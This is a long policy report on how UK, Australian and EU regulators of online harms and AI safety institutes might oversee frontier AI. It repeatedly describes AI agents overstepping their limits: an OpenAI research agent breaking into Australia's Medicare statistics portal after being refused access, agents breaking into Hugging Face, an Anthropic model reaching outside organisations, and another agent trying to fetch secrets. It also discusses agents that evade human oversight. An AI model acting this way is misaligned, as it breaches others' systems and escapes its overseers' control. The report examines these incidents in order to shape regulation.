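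The AI Security Institute (AISI) depends on the support of the government of the day because no statute establishes it. Ministers could change its focus, move it again or close it without a vote in Parliament, and a future government could do so if it found AISI's warnings unwelcome. By contrast, Parliament created Ofcom by statute, and although ministers can set strategic priorities for its online-safety work, they do not decide whether a company such as X has broken the law.

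AISI's access to new models also depends on people outside Britain. According to press reports, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from British testers. The developers could have agreed without breaking any British law, because AISI has no legal right to see a model. In October Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes the tests as following work with leading developers "and the US Government". That wording is consistent with officials having settled a disagreement, but it does not confirm that there was one.

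If AISI had Ofcom's powers, a legal right to test models would help with a developer that was merely reluctant. It would help less if the US government told a company in California to refuse, since the model, the staff and the computers would all be outside Britain. The British government could fine the company's UK business or restrict its products in Britain, but neither measure would let AISI's researchers examine the model.

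Using that threat would also hurt Britain. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, points out that the country has no general-purpose model developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models, including for finding security flaws. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Smith attributes this to regulatory friction. The 7% rate shows that companies sometimes hold products back from Britain but usually do not, even with the Online Safety Act in force. It does not measure how often a company would withdraw rather than accept a duty to let the government test its models.

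### Links between Ofcom and AISI

Together, the two bodies have much of what an overseer would need. In the Grok case, AISI's researchers could have tested how easily people could defeat the image generator's safeguards, and Ofcom could have demanded records showing what the companies knew. The two would be less effective in a frontier incident such as the Hugging Face break-in, because Ofcom's online-safety powers would probably not apply, leaving AISI's experts to work without them.

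Ofcom's main formal link on AI is with other regulators, through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The forum's other members are the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Information Commission, which regulates data protection. Society for Computers & Law reports that the forum has issued a joint statement on protecting people and businesses in an "agentic economy", in which AI agents do things on people's behalf. AISI is not a regulator and does not belong to the forum, so Ofcom and its peers discuss AI agents in a different body from the one that tests them for the government.

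Links between Ofcom and AISI are harder to see. Ofcom's October account of the Grok case does not mention AISI, even though the case concerned a model whose safeguards had failed in public. The Cabinet Office pairs AISI with the NCSC in its work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Ofcom and AISI may well talk, exchange staff or share research without announcing it. But if they have a standing agreement to investigate cases together, the Grok case was an obvious occasion to use it, and Ofcom gives no sign that it did.

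Two obstacles would slow cooperation between Ofcom and AISI even if both wanted it. The 2025 letter on AISI's remit excluded bias and free speech, so the institute's leaders have a reason to avoid cases that look like content moderation. The law also generally bars Ofcom from sharing confidential business information obtained using its powers, unless the company consents or an exception applies. Ofcom could more easily hire AISI's researchers as advisers on a case than give them X's files for their own work. Parliament could remove both obstacles, and removing the second would take only a short clause allowing Ofcom to disclose such information to AISI.

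### The cyber bill's AI clause

The government has put its newest AI powers in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates 2018 rules that require operators in sectors such as energy, transport, water and health, and some digital services, to protect the computer systems they depend on. Twelve regulators each enforce the existing rules in their own sector, according to the government's *Summary of the Bill*.

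Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* explains that the bill would make Ofcom the operational regulator for data centres, a role unrelated to online harm. The rules would cover independent data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing load, and those that a company runs only for itself if they have at least 10 megawatts. A site big enough to train a frontier model would be far above both thresholds. Ofcom would therefore deal regularly with companies that house AI computing in Britain, and its staff would learn about their security. But they would be checking that sites resist attack and keep running, and would not be asked to judge what customers' models were learning there.

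*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that in early September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national-security risks. The October announcement was more cautious. In it, the government promised to consider how the bill could deal with autonomous systems that evade human oversight, and how companies could report serious AI incidents and near misses. It tabled its amendment a week later, on 19 October.

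Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way for the government to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Smith reads it much more broadly, as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and make developers test their own models, with sanctions for those that refuse. The two accounts may be compatible, since investigating an incident properly could well involve an inspection and a test. How often officials could demand these would depend on regulations that ministers have yet to write.

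The clause could apply to foreign developers through their customers. If a British energy company built a control system on an American model, Smith argues, the developer could count as a critical supplier to a regulated company and come within the bill even without a British office. Smith is a critic of the plan, but her reasoning is plausible, and the clause would then give Britain legal power over the large developers without having to define a frontier model. It would be less suited to covering a developer's internal experiments. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype behind most of the trouble at Hugging Face, so no British energy company could have been using it.

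Miller's account in *Cyber security* is narrower than Smith's. He is the chief technology officer of HelmGuard, an AI security company, so he has a commercial interest in stricter monitoring. He says the clause lets the government gather information when "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident, and that companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. His example is an agent at his own company that tried to fetch secrets from live systems before the defences stopped it.

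If Miller is right, the clause would have helped too late in the OpenAI case, because officials could have asked questions only after the agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The warnings that mattered came weeks earlier, when the only known harm was inside OpenAI, and they look like near misses. The government has said it will examine near-miss reporting, and this case is a strong reason to make it compulsory, at least for frontier model developers.

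The bill's ordinary reporting rules are firmer. A regulated organisation would have to send a first notification within 24 hours of learning of a qualifying incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The rules would also cover significant breaches that had not yet disrupted a service. Notifications would go to the relevant regulator and the NCSC. For digital and managed service providers, that regulator is the Information Commissioner, so a cloud company's report about a runaway agent might go to neither Ofcom nor AISI.

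Smith and Miller both describe the new AI power as belonging to the government. The regulations could later assign the work to the twelve sector regulators, AISI or another body. Some peers wanted to settle on AISI. Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, and the UK Parliament amendment paper lists a new clause from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, headed "AI Security Institute: standards, inspection and enforcement powers". These proposals suggest that the government was not already planning to give AISI such powers. Lord Birt instead suggested a single Office for Cyber Resilience, but ministers rejected the single-regulator model.

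Clement-Jones also proposed a "kill switch" that would let the state intervene if an AI model malfunctioned or someone turned it into a weapon. The government resisted, replying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". That reply is fair for models running in American data centres but weaker for those in large British ones, which Ofcom is about to regulate.

As of early December 2026, the bill is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords are due to take the bill up again on 7 December. Smith warned in October that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine the AI clause. MPs did debate it in November, but the debate gives her warning some support. Miller recalls that when the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

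## Australia's eSafety Commissioner and AI services

Australia's eSafety Commissioner investigated both X and xAI over the Grok images, whereas Ofcom could investigate X but not xAI. Australian rules apply to most websites and apps, so they can cover a chatbot even if its users never see one another's posts. But eSafety seems to have had no part in the response when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June 2026.

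### From single images to product design

eSafety's older powers under the Online Safety Act 2021 deal with one picture and one victim at a time. Someone complains, and the office asks a platform to remove the material or orders it to. It can also take the person responsible to court, as eSafety's *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women* describes.

eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026), a collection of briefs for a Senate hearing in February, records 3,843 reports of intimate-image abuse in about six months, 34% more than a year earlier. Only 55 of them involved digitally altered images.

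The Act's newer tools, industry codes and standards, concern how a service works. They require services, including AI services, to have systems that limit the worst illegal material, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist propaganda. The standards took effect in December 2024, and eSafety set up an Enforcement Taskforce in June 2025. Since March 2026, a second group of codes has required AI services to keep children away from pornography and self-harm material. A company that breaches a code or standard risks a penalty of up to A$54.6 million, according to HeadTopics' *eSafety Assesses Candy AI Porn Site Over Age Verification Compliance* (2026).

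eSafety can also send a transparency notice, which makes a company explain how it is meeting the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations. Failing to meet the expectations carries no penalty, but failing to answer the notice can cost up to A$825,000 per contravention.

Complaints alone would have given eSafety almost no case against xAI over its chatbot, Grok. Between late November 2025 and mid-January 2026, eSafety's illegal-content team received 18 complaints about Grok. Where people supplied web addresses, staff checked the material and found nothing that met the legal threshold. Three more people complained about intimate images, and two of those images were no longer accessible when staff looked. eSafety opened its investigation of xAI after outside reports, including some from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-safety organisation.

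### The AI cases

On 16 October 2025 eSafety sent transparency notices to four companies that offer companion chatbots: Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* explains that the companies had to describe their safety systems over the previous three months. eSafety published the answers in March 2026, including details of the companies' own testing. Chub AI and Nomi had no dedicated moderators and did not test adequately for vulnerabilities or misuse, according to Biometric Update's *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids*. An overseer of frontier AI would also ask developers what they had tested and judge whether it was adequate, but on a larger scale.

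eSafety (2026) reported that Character.AI introduced age checks for Australians and removed the chat function for under-18s. Chai put its companions behind a subscription, and Nomi promised better age checks. Chub AI left Australia on 1 October, according to eSafety's Senate briefs, after the office had contacted the company about protecting children. That was two weeks before the notices, although eSafety has presented the departure as following them. The informal contact may therefore have mattered more than the notice.

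Several "nudify" services also left Australia. In September 2025 eSafety formally warned a UK-based company whose sites lacked adequate safeguards to prevent people from making child abuse material. By 27 November the company had blocked Australians from three services that together had about 100,000 visits a month, according to Cyber Daily's *UK-based ‘nudify’ app maker blocks Australian access* (2025). In May 2026 eSafety gave another popular service 14 days to add protections for children (eSafety, 2026). Three more services withdrew the next month, as eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts* records.

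It is a reasonable result when a nudify site leaves Australia, because schoolchildren there can no longer easily use it on their classmates. This result is much less useful for frontier oversight, because a company that leaves no longer has to explain its product to the regulator, and its AI agents running in California can still attack Australian computers.

The investigation of xAI began in January 2026, alongside an existing one into child abuse material on X. eSafety requested information from both companies. Ofcom had written to Commissioner Julie Inman Grant about Grok that month, and she suggested comparing notes, according to emails in eSafety's *LOG 179 Document Set* (2026). The standard behind the Australian investigation covered the creation of child abuse material but not intimate deepfakes of adults. Although eSafety could order the removal of a particular deepfake of an adult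 woman, it could not use the standard to make xAI stop Grok from producing such images. The investigation was still open in February, and it is unclear whether it has since led to a finding.

Among general-purpose chatbots, Grok has come closest to facing eSafety enforcement. In an earlier notice, eSafety asked X how it kept Grok from producing pro-terror material, but X challenged the notice and a tribunal sent the decision back to eSafety. As of February, eSafety had not sent OpenAI a transparency notice about ChatGPT. It told senators only that it could send more notices to AI companies in future.

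eSafety has also acted further up the supply chain, changing the conditions for distributing AI models. After talks with the regulator, Hugging Face changed its terms to require account holders to take steps to reduce the risk of people using their models to make child abuse or pro-terror material. Hugging Face must enforce those terms. eSafety did not have to show that any particular product had made an illegal image. The terms cover only these two kinds of content and do not require anyone to measure a model's other capabilities.

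### Resources and the cost of resistance

The government roughly quadrupled eSafety's ongoing funding in 2023, to A$42.5 million a year. Its staff are formally employees of Australia's communications regulator and have plenty of work besides AI. In the second half of 2025 they received 10,024 complaints about child sexual abuse material, a third more than a year earlier, and in January 2026 they had seven formal investigations open under the codes and standards. Their published AI cases required product knowledge, legal work and checks on safeguards, but none shows that eSafety employs people who can run a capability evaluation on a frontier model.

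Determined companies can also keep eSafety in legal disputes for years. In February 2023 eSafety asked X about child abuse material on its platform. It judged the answers inadequate and issued a fine of A$610,500, which X did not pay. X lost a court challenge in October 2024 and then lost its appeal, but in early 2026 eSafety was still in court seeking a penalty. Telegram answered another notice 160 days late and argued that eSafety had addressed it to the wrong company, but later dropped its case.

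eSafety did well to keep going, and the court victories should make later notices harder to resist. But three years is a very long time in AI. A frontier overseer with the same procedures could win its case after the developer had retired the model in question.

### The Medicare portal intrusion

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

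Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, learned of the intrusion 84 days after it happened.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing old test and training runs |
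| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and take the portal offline |
| 17 September | The agency briefs the responsible minister's senior advisers |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber officials and the AI Safety Institute learn of it |

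OpenAI caused most of the delay, including the roughly four weeks it took to send the email after recording the incident. The government then took nine days to tell its AI specialists. On 19 September an aide to the minister asked whether Services Australia had involved the AI Safety Institute, adding that "we will get asked when they were advised". The agency's security chief replied that it had not, because his team had focused on verifying the breach and limiting the damage.

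That was a sensible priority for a computer break-in. But the institute might have asked different questions, such as why the agent kept going after the portal refused it access, and whether other agents in the same tests had also done so.

eSafety does not appear among the bodies in this timeline, and it had little reason to. Its powers concern harmful material and conduct on services that Australians use, and here, as in the Hugging Face break-in, there was no public product or illegal post to investigate. Even eSafety's power to investigate AI services would have been of little use, because the relevant standard covers illegal content. A ministerial briefing on 18 September classed the breach as "low impact" and stated that it had no regulatory implications. Under the law at the time, that may well have been true, which is a good argument for changing the law.

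Other bodies took on the investigation. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced in late September that ASD, the country's electronic-intelligence and cyber-security agency, was helping with a forensic inquiry, and that a taskforce would review how the government handles such incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The Prime Minister's department led the resulting Rapid Review, and the government accepted all 18 of its recommendations. One was to consider compulsory reporting of AI misbehaviour within fixed deadlines, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

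### The October hearing

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

Kwon accepted a committee member's suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed Services Australia, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Australia learned about an intrusion into its own system because the company responsible chose to look for it and disclose it. Ministers had initially identified four websites that OpenAI's agents might have interacted with. By the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five.

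OpenAI was using around 7,000 dedicated processors to search its records for similar incidents, at a cost of more than US$500,000 (A$717,000) a day. No Australian agency could easily repeat that search, even if OpenAI handed over all the records. Anthropic told the committee that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website, but the committee had no independent way to check this.

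The hearing had some effect on OpenAI, or at least gave it a reason to describe its improvements in public. Kwon said the company now monitored its training models in real time and had reported another intrusion to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He also supported compulsory incident reporting. Public embarrassment can evidently do some good, but it works only after someone has found the incident, and it works best on a company that wants to do business in the country.

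### The AI Safety Institute and a planned regulator

The Australian AI Safety Institute opened in early 2026 inside the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. According to the Attorney-General's Department, it has begun testing frontier models, formed a research partnership with CSIRO, the national science agency, and finished a project on risks from groups of AI agents. It also has an agreement with Britain's AISI. *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*, published by DSIT, the UK's former science department, describes the agreement as part of a wider network for sharing good practice.

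The government committed A$29.9 million to set up the institute. At the rate Kwon described, OpenAI would spend that much in about six weeks on searching its own records. The British agreement is important because Australia is unlikely to match the larger UK institute's testing on its own.

It is unclear whether the institute has a standing arrangement with eSafety. The two could complement each other on chatbots, much as AISI and Ofcom could, but this would not have helped much in June, when neither knew about the intrusion.

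On 10 November the government proposed a new regulator instead of giving frontier oversight to eSafety. The regulator would enforce duties on security, risk management, independent evaluation and rapid incident reporting. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the staff for this work would come from. The government had not yet said which companies the law would cover or when it would start.

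The final report of Parliament's AI committee has since called for evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. It suggests that labs training models overseas could meet this requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes (Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises the proposals). Australia would then not have to send a team to every lab, but its oversight would depend on what foreign institutes are allowed to see and share. Britain's AISI, for example, relies on companies' consent.

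### The digital duty of care

eSafety's reach is growing too. On 25 November parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care law, which requires online services to take "appropriate action" to provide a safe environment. It covers AI tools that let people generate and share content, and foreign companies whose services Australians can use, according to Infobae's *Australia aprobó una ley que multará a redes sociales, juegos y chatbots* (2026). The duty begins 12 months after royal assent, the final formal step, and will replace the current codes and standards. The maximum penalty is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

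Companies must write a risk assessment at least once a year and before any important change, keep it for six years, and give it to eSafety within 30 days of a request. If a company replaced the model behind a popular chatbot with a much more capable one, eSafety could plausibly treat that as an important change and demand the assessment. Its staff would then see how a large developer prepares for a launch, which they have had little chance to do so far.

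The assessment would mainly cover harm to the service's users. For example, Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that, late in the bill's passage, the lower house added protection for children from chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence. A developer could assess such harms very well and still have no idea whether its agents could escape from a test.

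The law therefore extends to AI developers when they offer a service to Australians, but probably not when they train or test a model internally. OpenAI could owe Australians a duty of care for ChatGPT without having to give eSafety an explanation of the agent that entered the Medicare portal. The law's new removal and blocking notices are narrower. According to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*, they apply to apps and websites that people predominantly use to make fake nude images, or that were designed mainly for that purpose. A general-purpose model that can make such images would not normally be covered.

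## Digital Services Act enforcement and the EU AI Office

The European Commission houses its DSA enforcement teams and its AI Office in the same department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), whereas Britain and Australia keep online-harm regulation and frontier AI testing in separate bodies. If work on content harms helps an agency oversee frontier AI, the benefit is most likely to show up in DG CONNECT.

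### Who works where

DG CONNECT had 852 employees in 2025. It enforces rules on platforms, digital markets and AI, and also funds research and promotes European technology, according to the European Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology*. In its January 2026 organisation chart, Directorate A is the AI Office. Directorate F enforces the DSA where platforms affect society, which presumably includes most content harms. Directorate D enforces it where they affect markets. Each directorate has its own director, but all three answer to the same director-general and the same commissioner, Henna Virkkunen.

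Virkkunen took office in December 2024 and promised that the DSA enforcement team would grow to 200 people by the end of 2025, according to an article in European Business Review. It is unclear whether the team reached that size. It can get technical help from the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), which the Commission launched in 2023 to study the algorithms that platforms use to recommend and moderate content. ECAT belongs to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, so some of the people best able to analyze a platform's algorithms work outside DG CONNECT.

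Judging by their names, only two of the AI Office's six units, the AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit, mainly do oversight. The others cover robotics, innovation policy, health and AI for social good, and the European Commission's *European AI Office* lists promoting the use of AI among the office's tasks. TechRepublic's *What is the EU’s AI Office?* reported that the Commission planned for more than 140 staff when it set up the office in 2024. Two years later, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had just passed that number, with over 40 people in the safety unit, which works on the most dangerous models (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

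The AI Office also draws on scientific expertise from outside DSA enforcement. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the office and national authorities, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, became the office's Lead Scientific Adviser this summer and will help it assess general-purpose models, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*.

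### Whether anything has moved between the teams

There is little public evidence that DSA investigators and AI Office staff work together, and some evidence suggests that the AI Office gets its expertise from elsewhere. An organisation chart shows only that they could easily work together. Officials may, however, have changed teams or shared tools without announcing it.

The clearest formal link is ECAT's seat on the AI Board, an advisory body where national governments coordinate how they apply the AI Act. The seat lets ECAT's scientists advise on the Act, but that is far less than sharing a laboratory.

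Virkkunen's answer to Parliament is more revealing, because Piotr Müller, reacting to news about Anthropic's model Mythos, had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. As Pisonero Hernández reports it, Virkkunen pointed to the technical backgrounds of the safety unit's staff, particularly in cybersecurity. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports DG CONNECT, and Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos. The Commission thus cited its security specialists, not its experience with platforms, as evidence that it could handle a frontier model.

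The only documented staff move is also out of the AI Office. At least two members left for Britain's AISI in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface, has looked at how the DSA and the AI Act should divide responsibility for ChatGPT. She recommends that the DSA team and the AI Office connect their risk assessments and develop a shared risk matrix, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. She considers the remaining gap mainly institutional, even though the two teams are in the same department. Her recommendation suggests that the link between them does not yet work well.

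Prabhat Agarwal, a director for online platforms at DG CONNECT, said in February that generative AI would be a key issue for DSA enforcement this year (Brandstätter (2026), in *GenAI, design features are key for 2026 DSA enforcement, commission official says*). His staff therefore have to learn about chatbots, and probably already are, but what they learn may not reach the AI Office.

One DSA method looks worth borrowing. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* reports that, in a case about scam advertisements, the Commission compared Meta's first four annual risk assessments for Facebook and Instagram and found evidence that the risk had stayed largely unchanged. The AI Office could compare a developer's successive safety documents in the same way and ask why a danger that appears in each of them has not shrunk. This takes patience and a good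 archive more than skill in machine learning, but it works less well when each document describes a different and more capable model.

### Grok on X

In January 2026, the Commission opened its own DSA investigation into X over the Grok images (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). Each year, very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) must assess the serious risks their services create, and then reduce them. X has published three of these assessments. According to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), none mentions or assesses Grok as a risk.

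Vergnolle examined the legal and technical ties between X and Grok and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system", and that X should have assessed it in either case. X's reports treat child protection mostly as a question of who can open an account, and one describes the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Users later had Grok make at least 23,000 such images, according to an estimate Vergnolle cites.

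X's omission matters for frontier oversight because a model developer could also leave systems out of its risk report, and an overseer relying on that report would not learn about them. OpenAI's prototype in the Hugging Face case is the kind of system a developer might omit. Vergnolle wants the Commission to rule that platforms cannot exclude integrated services at will. Such a ruling would be a useful precedent for the AI Office, but not a binding one, because it would interpret a different law.

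The EU can reach further here than Ofcom because the AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models. The Commission can in principle question X about the platform under the DSA and xAI about the model under the AI Act. A joint inquiry would be the best available test of putting both kinds of oversight in one institution. Vergnolle discusses only the DSA investigation, which was still open on 3 December.

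### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which puts it under the strictest DSA duties. It was the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must then assess and reduce risks, including those to minors, mental health, elections and public security, and pay for an outside audit every year.

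The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites", and ChatGPT can search the web. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) sees the decision as confirmation that the DSA can cover kinds of service that did not exist when legislators drafted it. Vermeulen and Lemoine had argued for classifying ChatGPT as a search engine three years earlier.

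It is less certain how much of ChatGPT the decision covers. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and says it can examine the functionalities behind ChatGPT and related systems, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the decision more narrowly, as covering the part that retrieves web pages but not the part that converses. She adds that the platform label would have given OpenAI some protection from liability.

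If a teenager asks ChatGPT about self-harm and the model answers from what it learned in training, without a web search, the new duties might not cover the answer under Stan's reading. They would under a broad reading, since the user sees one product and often cannot tell whether it searched. The broad reading seems more sensible, and the risks to minors and mental health on the Commission's list would make little sense for a search function alone. OpenAI could still contest this reading in court.

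Even on the broad reading, the DSA covers only the product. In Uuk's summary of her argument, Böswald points out that the DSA neither regulates how companies build or train models nor directly binds AI developers. OpenAI has to comply only because it also runs a very large service. Still, from January the DSA team will receive a frontier developer's risk assessments, read its audits and meet its staff regularly. Of the agencies with a content-harm mandate, it will probably have the closest working relationship with OpenAI, and it will be able to reach the AI Office easily.

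### AI built into large platforms

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, in November 2025, and legislators reached a political deal on it in May. One aim was to give the AI Office more responsibility for finished products as well as models. The office now oversees AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. National authorities handle most other AI systems.

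Grok on X and ChatGPT both fit this description, so two teams in DG CONNECT now oversee the same products. The DSA team checks whether X or OpenAI has assessed and reduced the risks of its service, while the AI Office checks whether the AI system complies with the AI Act. The teams will need some of the same documents and will talk to some of the same lawyers, so if they coordinate badly, the companies could receive the same question twice.

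The Omnibus also amended the AI Act, which since 2 December has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material. The AI Office and national authorities share enforcement, but the AI Office would appear to be responsible for a system built into X. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed the ban and would rather see the Commission enforce the DSA vigorously.

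The ban adds image abuse to the AI Office's duties, so the crowding-out problem now applies to the frontier AI overseer itself. The office's separate units should help, provided that managers don't move staff out of the safety unit.

### The AI Office since August

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. If the earlier date is right, the office sent them about three weeks after gaining its powers and about six weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

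One set of requests, on safety and security, covered how developers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, whether independent outsiders evaluate them, and how the companies monitor models once the public can use them. According to *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, from the Polish broadcaster TVN24, Virkkunen said that this set went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and that the recipients of the August requests included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers. The other set covered copyright and training data. Virkkunen said it had about 20 recipients, but Mondaq puts the number at more than 30.

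The AI Office sent its questions with guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation. This suggests some expertise, since the office had to form a view of what a good evaluation looks like. Virkkunen conceded that assessing models is getting harder because they have become so advanced, and that it takes talent and time.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post relaying reporting by Euronews, links the requests to the Hugging Face break-in and to Anthropic's disclosure that a model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to the post, OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. This makes the requests look more like an incident investigation than the general survey that Virkkunen described to TVN24, though they could be both.

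Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers those incidents. The Act generally exempts testing that a company does before releasing a model, and according to Uuk's summary of a New York Times article, the newspaper described the Hugging Face case as falling into a murky area for that reason. The AI Office can still ask about security at a company whose other models are on sale, and the answers may well cover the test systems too. But a question about how a developer monitors models on the market would not cover a prototype that was never released. The AI Office, the only one of these authorities that legislators equipped to supervise frontier models, has therefore met much the same boundary as the content-harm regulators, between a product in use and an experiment inside the company.

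The AI Office does not appear to have fined a model developer yet, but four months is too short a period to draw much of a conclusion from that. The office has gathered information quickly, though outsiders cannot yet judge what it has learned from it.

### How long a DSA case takes

The DSA team has a longer record, and its main weakness is speed. The Commission opened its case against X, the first company it fined under the law, on 18 December 2023. On 12 July 2024 it sent X preliminary findings that the company's paid blue ticks misled users and that it gave the public and researchers too little access to its advertising archive and data. X could then inspect the file and reply. The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, almost 17 months after the preliminary findings and 718 days after opening the case.

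| Case | Opened | Latest formal step | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: blue ticks, advertising archive, data access | December 2023 | Fine, December 2025 | Nearly 24 months |
| Meta: scam advertisements | April 2024 | Preliminary findings, December 2026 | About 31 months |
| Meta: addictive design | May 2024 | Preliminary findings, July 2026 | About 26 months |
| X: Grok | January 2026 | No decision by 3 December 2026 | More than 10 months so far |

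The Meta cases have not reached a final decision either. According to the Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs*, Meta can examine the file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators before deciding whether to impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide revenue.

The Commission has supervised the largest platforms since April 2023 and has opened more than a dozen proceedings, according to the German news site inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. It has issued 20 preliminary findings of a breach but has fined only X and the Chinese retailers Temu and AliExpress, for a total of €870 million. Some critics call the Commission hesitant. It replies that its decisions must survive in court and need careful proof, and that it wants better services, not fines for their own sake. In late November it closed another case against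 Meta after the company promised, among other things, to make it easier to report illegal content.

The Commission spent 718 days on its case against X, but the ruling on blue ticks was still worth having because X was still selling them. Developers replace frontier models much sooner. Some leading developers release new models more often than every eight weeks, but even at that pace a developer would release 12 in 718 days, and the decision would concern a model that few customers still used.

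The comparison is a little unfair to the Commission, because a fine is the last step and a company may change its behaviour long before then. A request for information takes only weeks. The DSA record suggests that an overseer of frontier models would have to prevent harm through early questions, negotiated changes and temporary orders rather than count on a final decision. It would also do better to rule on practices that outlast any one model, such as how a developer isolates its agents, than on the model itself.

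### Staff, hiring and political control

Critics of the AI Office most often complain about its size. Days before enforcement began, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people, slightly below Virkkunen's figure of over 40. The office has about ten developers to watch, so 40 people would mean four per developer if none of them spent time writing guidance or answering parliamentary questions. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has argued that the safety and compliance units alone need at least 200 people.

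Hiring was slow from the start. The AI Office advertised for technology specialists in March 2024 but did not publish its first call for legal and policy staff until late that year, according to European Business Review. Funding may partly explain this. Britain's AISI started with £100 million and the AI Office with €46.5 million, according to figures cited by Transformer. The two compete for many of the same people, and the departures to London suggest that AISI was winning in 2025.

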